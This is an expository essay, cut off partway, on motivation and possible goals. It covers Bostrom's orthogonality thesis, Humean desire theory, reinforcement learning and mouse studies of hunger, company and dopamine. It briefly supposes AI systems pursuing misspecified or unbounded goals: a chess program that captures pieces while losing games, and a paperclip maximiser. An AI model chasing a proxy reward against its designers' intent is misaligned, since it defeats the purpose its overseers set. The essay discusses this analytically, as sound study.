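# Whether the mechanisms of human motivation limit which goals an agent can have

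## Three questions about motivation and possible goals

Motivation is whatever moves a person or an animal to act, such as hunger, curiosity, affection or a plan made last week. Psychologists and neuroscientists have traced a good part of it to specific mechanisms, including circuits that detect what the body lacks, a system that uses the chemical messenger dopamine to learn which things are rewarding, and systems that plan and choose. Philosophers have studied motivation for longer, mostly asking what a desire is and whether reasoning can produce one. More recently, researchers who think about advanced artificial intelligence have taken up the subject because they want to know what goals a machine might come to pursue without a human's bodily needs or childhood.

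An agent's motivational architecture consists of the parts that produce its goals and turn them into action, and the way those parts connect. This architecture may limit what the agent can want. Humans want food, company, revenge, the success of a hockey team and an end to injustice. As far as we know, hardly anyone has wanted counting the grains of sand on one beach to be their whole purpose in life. Perhaps human motivational architecture can't produce such a goal, perhaps no agent could have it, or perhaps humans could have it but circumstances rarely lead them to it.

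### Wanting coffee, and wanting to be a good parent

Ruth wakes up tired and fills the kettle to make coffee. Filling the kettle is an instrumental goal, one she pursues as a means to something else. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. If Ruth drinks coffee only to stay awake at work, drinking it is an instrumental goal too. If she would still want a cup on a free Sunday when she had no reason to stay awake, she wants it at least partly for its own sake. People often want something for both kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

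Some years later Ruth has a daughter and wants to be a good parent. A desire is a lasting state of wanting something, which tends to cause action towards it, and this one lasts for decades. For most of an ordinary day it is inactive, because Ruth is thinking about invoices. Philosophers call a desire "standing" when it is inactive and "occurrent" when it is active in the mind. Much of what Ruth does out of this desire, such as reading to her daughter at bedtime, is part of being a good parent rather than a means to it. Filling the kettle, by contrast, is only a means to drinking coffee.

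Theories differ on what it is to desire something. On the most widely held theory, it is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring that thing about. On rival theories, desire is mainly a matter of pleasure, judgments of goodness, attention or learning.

### Reward and value

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn what to do by trial and error. Sutton and Barto's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the field, describes a learner that isn't told which actions to take and must discover which ones bring the most reward. The reward is a numerical signal of how good or bad the present outcome is. At each time step, the agent registers the state of its surroundings and acts, then receives a reward and enters a new state. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to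 each situation or outcome.

Suppose Ruth's first mouthful of coffee gives a reward of 1 and everything before it gives 0. A learner that went only by immediate reward would have no reason to leave the bed. What gets it moving is a value estimate, a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Later rewards usually count for less. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the total that the agent tries to maximise, on average, as

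$$r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. If the coffee arrives on the third step, getting up is worth γ², which is 0.81 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0 it is worth nothing, and Ruth stays in bed. If she opens the cupboard and finds the tin empty, her estimate drops. The gap between the reward obtained or newly predicted and the reward expected before is the prediction error, and many learning systems use it to correct their estimates.

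The learner also has a policy, which determines what action it takes in each situation. Some learners have a model of their environment too, which lets them predict what an action would lead to before they try it.

A situation can have low reward but high value. Sitting up all night with a feverish child is unpleasant for Ruth, but if such nights regularly lead to things that reward her, a good estimator will assign them a high value. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since without reward there would be nothing for values to predict, but agents still choose according to value.

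The same book's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, places the boundary of the agent at the limit of its control, however much it knows about what lies beyond. Ruth's rewards lie outside the agent, even though her own body computes them, because she cannot change them at will. She may know everything about caffeine and still be unable to decide that coffee will taste of nothing.

In that chapter Sutton and Barto also propose the reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of expected total reward. In an exercise two pages earlier, they ask readers to look for goal-directed tasks that the framework doesn't fit. Ruth might suggest her wish for her daughter to do well, which she would say involves no number in her head. Designers of machines have a different problem, because the reward they set may not produce the result they want. A chess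 program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. So it is safer to use "reward" for what a learning system learns from and "final goal" for what an agent pursues for its own sake. We need evidence to show how the two are related in any given agent.

### The three questions

It is easy to slide between three questions about goals and machinery:

1. Which goals can humans come to have, given the machinery they have?
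2. Does any agent with goals need machinery of that kind?
3. Does an agent with human-like goals, or with human-compatible goals, need it?

If Ruth could only have come to love her daughter through brain circuits that respond to an infant's face and smell, that would be a fact about humans. It would not settle whether a robot nanny could have the girl's welfare as a final goal in some other way, and it would be irrelevant to a robot that only fetches coffee.

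In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives a reason to expect the answers to differ. He pictures a space of all possible minds in which human minds form a small cluster. Even Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill, who seem to us about as different as two people can be, are close together in that space. An evolved alien would probably care about food, temperature, injury and offspring, and perhaps about its reputation if its species were social. Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. If he is right, even a complete survey of human wants would cover very little of the space.

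Whether a goal is human-like and whether it is human-compatible are separate questions. A human-like goal is a final goal of a kind that humans have. A human-compatible goal is one that leaves humans well off when a capable agent pursues it, whether or not humans have it themselves. Wanting to dominate one's neighbours is human-like, but it would be disastrous in a very capable agent. People might benefit from a machine that wanted nothing for itself and only wanted to do what they would ask of it after careful thought, though no human has ever been like that.

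### Four ways to rule a goal out

The claim "an agent like that could never want such a thing" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Saying that an agent cannot have a goal can mean that the agent cannot represent it. Rats seem to want to get away from cats and to be near other rats, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they seem to have no concept of goodness. A rat can look after its pups, but on this view it cannot have the goal of being a *good* parent, because it lacks the concept it would need to represent that goal.

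An agent may also be able to represent a goal but unable to learn to have it. Imagine a version of Ruth whose rewards depend only on coffee, so they never vary with how her daughter is doing. She understands what it would be to care about her daughter, but she can't learn to do it by trial and error. *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (Sinhababu 2009) claims that human reasoning can change a desire only if some desire was among its premises. If so, Ruth could come to care through reasoning instead only if an argument connected her daughter to something she already wants, which for her means coffee. The philosopher Michael Smith is more hopeful, because he thinks that believing one would want something if one were rational tends to produce the desire.

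A goal may also fail to last. In Bostrom's example, an intelligent mind that can modify itself urgently wants to be stupid. It can have that desire, but it may not stay intelligent for long. In a less extreme case, a person who doesn't much like children decides to have one, and correctly predicts that she will come to value the child for its own sake.

Last, a goal may be possible but unlikely. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume remarks that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He did not expect anyone to have this preference. Counting sand for its own sake is probably another unlikely goal. A human can represent it, and people have taken up stranger pursuits, so the fact that nobody wants to count sand is weak evidence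 that nobody could want to.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known claim about which goals are possible. He claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His examples are highly capable agents whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi or to maximise the number of paperclips.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He leaves open whether a mind with bizarre goals could count as fully rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, which is all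 his thesis requires. He makes a similar argument about objective moral facts. Even if fully grasping them would motivate anyone who did so, an agent might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

Several other qualifications come with the thesis:

- A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex goals, because complex goals take up memory.
- An agent may only count as *having* a goal if the goal is integrated with the way it makes decisions, and that takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence.
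- In minds that can modify themselves, some combinations may be unstable, as with the wish to be stupid.
- The thesis concerns logical possibility. In a footnote Bostrom adds that it may be far from easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent some chosen goal, including one that respects humans, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

These match the senses of "ruled out" quite well. The limit on memory is a limit on what a system can represent, and the point about self-modification is about what lasts. The footnote is the closest to being about what an agent can learn, but its only claim is that the job may be hard. The thesis itself describes which points on the graph are possible but doesn't cover how an agent gets to any of them. Most of what scientists know about human motivation is about how people come to have their goals.

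### Beliefs, desires and Hume

Bostrom compares his thesis with the Humean theory of motivation, according to which beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Hume's own example is a merchant who adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. The sum helps him do so, but the arithmetic alone doesn't move him to do anything. Reason can discover that one thing causes another, but if a person is indifferent to both, the discovery won't affect what he does. In the same way, Ruth's belief that there is coffee in the cupboard gets her out of bed only because she wants coffee.

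The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the Humean view as probably still the dominant one. Its opponents, among them Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon, think that moral beliefs are an exception. Some hold that if Ruth believes she ought to keep a promise to her daughter, the belief moves her directly, at least a little. Others hold that the belief first produces a desire, which then moves her together with the belief. Humeans often answer that only desires have the right "direction of fit", meaning that a desire is supposed to get the world to match it, whereas a belief is supposed to match the world. *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (2019) attacks the assumption that desires have some special feature that motivation requires and belief must lack.

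Sinhababu defends a strong version of the theory, but only for human beings. He thinks it is not a necessary truth, so agents with a different psychology might be moved by belief alone. Even if he is right about humans, the question about agents in general would remain open.

Someone might object to Bostrom's thesis by arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe, say, that suffering is bad, and that this belief would give it decent motives. Hume's theory would block this objection because it holds that beliefs never motivate by themselves. But Bostrom does not want his thesis to depend on Hume's theory, and he describes three ways it could be true even if Hume was wrong.

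Even if believing that suffering is bad motivates whoever believes it, the agent that wants digits of pi might still pursue them. Its standing desire for digits may be stronger than the motivation the belief provides. Hume's opponents can easily accept this, since hardly any contemporary philosopher thinks that moral motivation ordinarily overrides every other kind. Alternatively, the agent may never form the belief, if even very high intelligence does not guarantee that a mind acquires motivating beliefs. Or the agent may be built so differently from us that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires. The dispute over whether beliefs or desires motivate would then not apply to it, though its builders might still be able to give it any goal they liked.

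### The human machinery in outline

Human motivation starts with sensing needs. Brain circuits track the state of the body, and innate drives, which are inborn dispositions to treat certain states as rewarding or punishing, make eating when hungry feel like a good idea. Learning then gives value to whatever predicts these states, so the smell of a café matters to Ruth before she has drunk anything. Such cues come to motivate her in their own right. This kind of wanting can occur without liking, the pleasure of actually getting the thing, so she may crave a third cup and hardly enjoy it. When motivations compete, people choose between them partly by habit and partly by planning. This ability to choose also lets them take on goals simply because somebody asked them to.

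Some social and abstract goals may grow out of social drives, whose rewards depend on what other people feel, do or think. Being a good parent is a goal of this kind, and the source of its reward is much harder to identify than it is for getting coffee.

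## Innate drives: how the body's needs become rewards

Suppose Ruth skips breakfast. By eleven o'clock she is short of energy, and she finds toast much more attractive than she did at eight. Her brain must have some way of measuring the shortage and making toast more rewarding in response. Most of what researchers know about these two steps comes from mice, because in mice they can record from one type of neuron at a time and switch it on or off.

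### Sensing what the body lacks

Animals monitor their energy, salt, water and temperature with sensors in the spinal cord, the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, according to *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds*. Information about energy travels largely in the blood. Levels of the hormone leptin reflect how much fat the body has stored, insulin reflects carbohydrate, and ghrelin rises with hunger. The arcuate nucleus, the part of the hypothalamus that responds to all three, lies at the very bottom of the brain, which *Optogenetic and chemogenetic insights into the food addiction hypothesis* describes as a good position for picking up signals from the blood. For thirst, neurons in two small forebrain structures sense the body's water balance more directly, because these structures lack the barrier that separates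 most brain tissue from the blood.

*Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* describes a separate route for signals from the gut and mouth. It runs from the vagus nerve into the brainstem, then through a relay called the parabrachial nucleus to the dopamine system.

One need can also affect the neurons that respond to another. In *Cold-induced hyperphagia requires AgRP neuron activation in mice*, researchers cooled the platform under a mouse from 30°C to 14°C within a minute, and its hunger neurons quickly became more active. Keeping warm uses energy, so a cold mouse presumably benefits from starting to eat before its energy stores run down.

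### What hunger neurons do

These hunger neurons, called AgRP neurons after a protein they release, are in the arcuate nucleus. Switching them on makes a full mouse eat voraciously. If experimenters silence or destroy them, a mouse stops eating.

AgRP neurons might get a mouse to eat by making food more attractive or by making hunger unpleasant. Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found evidence that hunger is unpleasant. Mice avoided having their AgRP neurons switched on. When the experimenters silenced the neurons, the mice came to prefer the flavours and places they experienced at the time. Mice also learned to avoid whatever accompanied the activation of a separate group of neurons that promotes thirst. Betley and colleagues concluded that the activity of these neurons works as a negative teaching signal, and that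 animals learn to like whatever reduces it.

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) report that AgRP neurons in hungry mice quieten mostly before eating starts, rather than slowly over the meal. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre while the mice moved around. When mice that had fasted overnight got a pellet of ordinary food, the signal was 37% lower after five minutes, and about 96% of the change came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had almost no effect, and neither did a pellet if the mouse had been eating freely. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54% in fasted mice and by 24% in mice that weren't hungry.

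Peanut butter that the mice could see and smell but not eat also lowered the activity, though by less. When the experimenters removed the food, the activity rose again, about ten times more slowly than it had fallen. Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as a prediction of the meal's effects that fades if no meal follows.

If most of the unpleasantness is gone before the first bite, the negative teaching signal doesn't easily explain why the mouse eats. The same paper suggests that mice learn from experience that the feeling returns if they find food and don't eat it. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* offers a rival account. Researchers stimulated AgRP neurons before any food was available and then offered some. Mice came to prefer the foods and flavours that had followed stimulation, and a single trial was enough to make them overeat the food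 they were given. On this account, the neurons make food more rewarding, and this effect outlasts their activity. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (Chen, Essner and colleagues, 2019) attributes the lasting effect to NPY, a chemical messenger that the neurons release.

The review *Obesity* says it is still controversial whether hunger is pleasant or unpleasant, and suggests that the answer may depend on whether food is available. Hunger would then be pleasant when a meal is within reach, as in a restaurant, and unpleasant when there is nothing to eat.

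To become a reward, a bodily need has to reach the system that learns. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* traces one path in mice. AgRP neurons act through another part of the hypothalamus to lift some of the inhibition on dopamine neurons. This increased the dopamine response to food, but it didn't raise dopamine levels by itself or change the responses to a non-food object or a drug. So hunger, at least through this path, makes the mouse value food more without making it value everything more.

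### A formula for need and reward

Reinforcement learning takes the numerical reward as given. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes that the brain computes this reward from the state of the body.

They describe that state as a list of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature. Each quantity has a current level $h_i$ and a set point $h_i^*$, the level that is best for the animal. The drive is the distance of the whole state $H$ from its set points:

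$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

If an outcome changes the state by an amount $K$, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

The constants $m$ and $n$ determine how steeply the drive grows, and Keramati and Gutkin assume $n > m > 1$. When there is only one quantity, setting $n = 4$ and $m = 2$ makes the drive equal to the squared distance. Suppose the set point for Ruth's energy is 10 and a slice of toast adds 2.

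| Energy before the toast | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same toast is worth 12, 4 or −4 depending on when she eats it, even though she hasn't learned anything new about it.

Other needs also affect how much the toast is worth. If Ruth is at 6 for energy and also 4 units short of water, her drive is the square root of 4⁴ + 4⁴, or about 22.6. The toast lowers her drive to about 16.5, so the toast is worth 6.1, about half what it was when she wasn't thirsty. This fits a large body of experiments in which one need suppresses interest in others. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for example, and animals short of calcium lose some of their appetite for phosphorus.

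Although relief from hunger is rewarding, an agent that discounts later rewards loses out by starving first to get more relief. Falling from 10 to 6 gives Ruth a reward of −16, and four units of food then give her 16, so if she counted later rewards in full, she would have no reason to prefer staying comfortable. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the food one step later, the relief is worth only 14.4, which leaves her with a net loss of 1.6. The longer she waits to eat, the larger the loss. Keramati and Gutkin prove that for any discount factor below 1, the behaviour that collects the most discounted reward also keeps the discounted total of the body's deviations lowest.

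But that holds only if the brain is right, on average, about what food and drink do to the body, and it has to judge this before digestion. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to press a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and provided a yellow one. For some animals, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and they made a habit of pressing it until they had drunk enough. For others, it sent the same amount straight to the stomach, and they never made a habit of pressing it, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. In the model, the reward depends on an estimate based on taste and smell, while the body's state depends on what it actually receives. Saccharin, which is sweet but contains no calories, is attractive because the estimate is wrong. The early drop in AgRP activity looks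 like a similar estimate made from farther away.

The model also covers needs that haven't arisen yet. In one experiment, animals received a cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, they learned to counteract the fall. On the ninth day, they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations that reproduce known results. The theory's more distinctive prediction is that a large enough portion should be less rewarding than a moderate one, because it overshoots the body's ideal level. If Ruth starts at level 6, four units of food are worth 16 to her, but six are worth 12. In simpler models, which multiply portion size by hunger, the reward keeps rising as the portion grows. Keramati and Gutkin propose this prediction as a test of the theory but do not report running it. Later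 papers that build on the framework include *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

### Having enough

A drive with a set point is satiable, meaning that more of the same eventually has no value, and then negative value. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has no set point, so if the millionth paperclip is worth as much to it as the first, it always has a reason to make another.

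Real appetites don't always stop at the set point. To model people who eat rich food when they aren't hungry, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$ to the reward, which depends on how palatable the food is and not on need. Suppose Ruth is at 10 and is offered cake with the same energy as the toast but a bonus of 5. A slice is worth −4 + 5 = 1, so she eats it. The next slice would take her from 12 to 14 and be worth −12 + 5 = −7, so she stops. The bonus takes her past the set point, but there is still a limit to how much she eats.

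An agent with only satiable drives can still have ambitious goals. Ruth can eat only so much today, but she will be hungry again tomorrow and next winter, so she might fill a very large larder. She can also learn to value money, which doesn't reduce hunger itself, because it buys food. Discounting limits these goals somewhat, since meals far in the future count for little.

### Needing company

It is less obvious that company could have a set point, because it isn't a substance in the blood. To study this in mice, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female siblings for up to five days and then reunited them for ten minutes. In all six strains tested, mice spent more time interacting after isolation, and longer isolation had a stronger effect, up to a ceiling at about five days. In the most sensitive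 strain, an hour together made up for five days apart. Isolation didn't make the mice keener to investigate objects, which suggests that they wanted company and were not just bored.

The researchers found neurons in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus that were active while a mouse was alone and became quiet as soon as it had company. When they activated these neurons in mice that lived in groups, the mice sought more contact. The mice also avoided the chamber where the neurons had been activated, as they do when hunger neurons are activated. Silencing the neurons reduced the burst of socializing when isolated mice were reunited with others.

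Another group of neurons became active at reunion. Most of them are inhibitory, and they connect directly to the isolation neurons. Stimulating them made isolated mice less sociable when they met, and mice liked the chamber where they got the stimulation. These neurons also connect to the brain's dopamine neurons, and dopamine release rose at reunion. But silencing the reunion neurons did not make the mice more sociable, perhaps because the method missed some of the neurons or because mice have other ways of registering that they have had enough social contact.

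Touch matters much more than sound or smell in how a mouse's brain detects company. Liu and colleagues separated siblings with a perforated divider, so that they could hear and smell each other but not make proper contact. After three days the mice were as eager for company as if they had been alone. Isolated mice also preferred running through a tunnel lined with soft cloth to running through a bare one, and thirty trips through the cloth tunnel made them less sociable afterwards. Running through the cloth inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons. Soft cloth can therefore meet part of an isolated mouse's need for company.

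These results came from one strain, and a less sociable strain showed no preference for cloth. They may not carry over to people either, since Ruth gets some benefit from a phone call.

### Curiosity

In *Two subsystems*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes (2026) says he thinks humans probably have an innate drive for curiosity. Such a drive could explain why a two-year-old opens every drawer in the kitchen. Adam Marblestone's essay in the magazine *Asterisk* describes rewards for play and exploration, activities that aren't useful at the time but teach skills that matter later.

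It is hard to say what the set point of a drive like curiosity would be, because no organ runs low on facts. The girl loses interest in each drawer once she knows what is in it, but she then moves on to the next, so her curiosity as a whole is open-ended. One could still make it fit the formula by supposing that she prefers a certain amount of novelty per hour and is bored by less and bewildered by more, which might well describe her. But at a steady rate of novelty her knowledge would still grow without limit, so a set point for the rate doesn't give her a point at which she knows enough.

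An open-ended drive such as curiosity may also fail to lead a learner to anything useful. Byrnes, whose main concern is artificial learners, worries that one with curiosity alone might spend eternity finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. He thinks something has to direct it toward the right things, and cites evidence from newborns that the human brainstem forces attention onto faces. He also argues that an innate curiosity drive may be needed only early on. A learner that already knows a good deal can seek information because doing so has helped it before, and its curiosity is then an instrumental goal.

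### What a newborn can find rewarding

Brains need inherited detectors for rewards such as sugar, touch and faces. Byrnes argues that these detectors must be fairly crude. On his account, more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch, and which of its neurons come to represent debt or popularity depends on a person's experience. Genes therefore can't connect a reward to those neurons in advance, but they can build separate detectors in the hypothalamus and brainstem. For example, a mouse runs from a dark blob that expands in the upper part of its view, which is often a bird, without needing a concept of a bird.

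Marblestone cites as support a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if those regions held the detailed instructions produced by evolution. The evidence is indirect, however, and Marblestone describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

If the account is roughly right, only features that inherited circuits can detect are rewarding from birth. Ruth's daughter can be born liking sweetness, warmth and being held, but not good school reports or an end to injustice. This limits her reward function at birth but doesn't by itself settle which final goals she can acquire, because learning can attach value to things that no inherited circuit can detect. Even at birth, the limit applies only to the features that trigger a reward, so anything with those features can be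 rewarding. Saccharin is rewarding because it tastes sweet, although the taste for sweetness evolved long before anyone made saccharin.

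## Dopamine and learning: how new things come to be wanted

Ruth's fourteen-month-old daughter bounces in her chair when she hears the fridge open. She was born liking sweetness, but no inherited circuit detects fridge doors. She has learned that the sound often comes before apple juice, and now the sound matters to her too. According to the most influential account of this kind of learning, dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal prediction errors, which change what she expects and seeks. Several recent experiments don't fit that account.

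### Learning from surprise

Leon Kamin's experiments on rats in the 1960s showed that an animal does not always learn to connect a cue with a reward when the two occur close together, as psychologists had once assumed it would. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) explains these experiments. Suppose a rat has fully learned that a tone comes before food, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone. The rat learns very little about the light, even though it comes before the food every time, because the tone already predicts the food and so the food is no surprise. Psychologists call this effect blocking. If the experimenter also changes the amount or kind of food, the rat does learn about the light.

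The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 made the amount an animal learns on each trial depend on the gap between outcome and prediction. It has no notion of time, though, so it can't describe what happens between the tone and the food. Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference learning, which they developed in the 1980s, applies the same idea at every moment. When a learner moves from situation $s$ to the next situation $s'$ and receives reward $r$ on the way, the prediction error is

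$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V$ is the value estimate and γ is the discount factor. The error is the reward, plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the current one. The learner then corrects its estimate for the situation it has just left:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The learning rate α is the fraction of the error added to the value estimate. Because the formula includes $V(s')$, a change in expected future reward can produce an error before any reward arrives, as it did when Ruth found the coffee tin empty.

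Suppose the juice is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting, so γ is 1. The fridge opens at unpredictable times, so the girl's estimate just before the sound stays at 0. The error at the sound is the value she has learned to give the sound, and the error at the juice is 1 minus that value.

| Trial | Error at the sound | Error at the juice | Value of the sound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
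| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

With each trial, the error at the juice shrinks and the error at the sound grows. On the fourth trial, Ruth opens the fridge, takes out the mustard and closes the door. The sound produces an error of 0.875, and when the expected juice doesn't come, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875. The value of the sound then drops to about 0.44.

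This example treats the wait for the juice as a single step. The usual model divides the wait into many short situations, each with its own value estimate, so that the disappointment occurs at the right moment. Value then takes more trials to spread back to the sound.

### Dopamine neurons and prediction errors

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys changes much like the errors in the table. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80% of the neurons in those experiments fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue for reward appeared. These neurons didn't change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when an expected reward didn't come. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a later task with several steps, in which the neurons' responses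 closely matched the difference between the sum of future rewards and the monkey's prediction of that sum.

Recordings like these can't show that dopamine causes learning, since the neurons might only reflect learning that happens elsewhere. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used blocking to test whether it does. They taught rats that a tone meant sugar water, then added a light to the tone. Normally the rats would have learned little about the light. But the researchers had made the rats' dopamine neurons respond to a laser, and they activated the neurons for a second whenever the sugar water arrived, to imitate a surprise.

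When the light later came on alone, these rats went looking for sugar water more than the control rats did. One control group lacked the sensitive neurons, and another received the same stimulation between trials, when it couldn't affect what they learned about the light. The difference was clear on the first test trial but only a trend over all three. Stimulation also didn't make rats prefer one flavour of sugar water over another, which suggests it hadn't just made the reward better.

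In a second experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar water with plain water. Control rats quickly lost interest in the tone, while rats that received stimulation along with the water largely kept responding. The next day, without stimulation, these rats still went to the spout sooner than the control rats but no longer spent more time there.

It is less clear what the rats learned. The light might have become good in itself, or it might only have come to signal that sugar water was on its way. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments that favour the second possibility. Researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events follow which. The rats linked the earlier cues to whatever came next, whether a reward or a neutral cue, but the earlier cues didn't acquire value of their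 own. Chang and colleagues (2017) found that suppressing brief dopamine bursts stopped rats from learning even about a change of flavour that made the reward neither better nor worse. A signal that carried only value would not have helped the rats learn about that change.

The value estimate in the formula is a single number. If the juice comes half the time, the girl's estimate will hover around 0.5, and she can't tell from that number whether to expect a full portion half the time or half a portion every time. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) propose in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* that dopamine neurons together encode the whole range of possible rewards.

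Different neurons weigh good and bad surprises differently. Suppose one estimate moves three times as far after a good surprise as after an equally large bad one. With juice on half the trials, it settles at 0.75, where the bad surprises are three times as large as the good ones and the two balance. An estimate with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. If the girl always got half a portion, both would settle at 0.5, so the spread between the estimates distinguishes the two cases. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar mixture of optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the monkey cortex. On this proposal, an agent can learn much more about its prospects, but it still learns from prediction errors.

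### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues reject the prediction-error account in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). They suggest that when something important happens, an animal looks back in memory for whatever came before it more often than chance would explain. In their view, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning.

The difference between looking forward and looking back is easy to miss. Suppose Ruth opens the fridge ten times a day and pours juice once. Only 10% of fridge sounds lead to juice, but the sound comes before 100% of the juice. A learner that stores the second figure can work out the first with Bayes' rule, by multiplying it by the number of juices per fridge opening:

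$$P(\text{juice after sound}) = P(\text{sound before juice}) \times \frac{P(\text{juice})}{P(\text{sound})} = 1 \times \frac{1}{10}$$

Jeong and colleagues set up eleven tests for which the two accounts give different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region where many researchers expect to see prediction errors. In one test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, every twelve seconds on average. If dopamine signaled prediction errors, the response should have shrunk a little as the mice got used to the place and came to expect sugar there, but it grew. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth wasn't due to their finding out that sugar was good.

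In another test, the researchers lengthened the wait between a tone and the sugar from three seconds to nine. The mice learned to wait before licking, but their dopamine response to the tone hardly changed, even though discounting for the longer delay should have made the tone less valuable. In a third test, the researchers stopped giving sugar after the tone, and the dopamine response to the tone was still positive long after the mice had stopped licking.

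In a newer study, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave two groups of mice the same tone followed by the same sugar water. One group waited a minute between trials and the other ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn, and the second needed 8.8. Both took about the same total time, so removing nine out of every ten trials did not slow learning. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared about ten times sooner, counted in trials. One could make the learning rate in the temporal-difference formula grow with the gap between rewards, but the standard theory gives no reason to do so. Burke and colleagues' model, in which the learner looks back from each reward, does give a reason.

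These results are strong evidence against the simplest prediction-error model, but they come from mice in simple tasks, and one laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco produced both papers. Prediction-error theorists can also adjust their models. For instance, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which looks more like motivation than surprise. But Dudhabhate and Costa point out that the temporal-difference formula can produce such ramps if value climbs steeply enough near the goal.

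Dudhabhate and Costa find it harder to reconcile the standard temporal-difference theory with evidence that dopamine helps animals learn when there is no reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats that were learning which neutral cues follow one another. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting those cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. One way to preserve the theory is therefore to broaden it, so that dopamine signals errors in predicting many features of the world, of which value is only one. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will probably either make major revisions to the theory or abandon it.

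### Repeating what one has done before

Some dopamine signals seem to be unrelated to value. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether they heard mostly high or mostly low tones. Dopamine release at the back of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives much of the brain's dopamine, accompanied the mouse's movement and barely changed with the reward.

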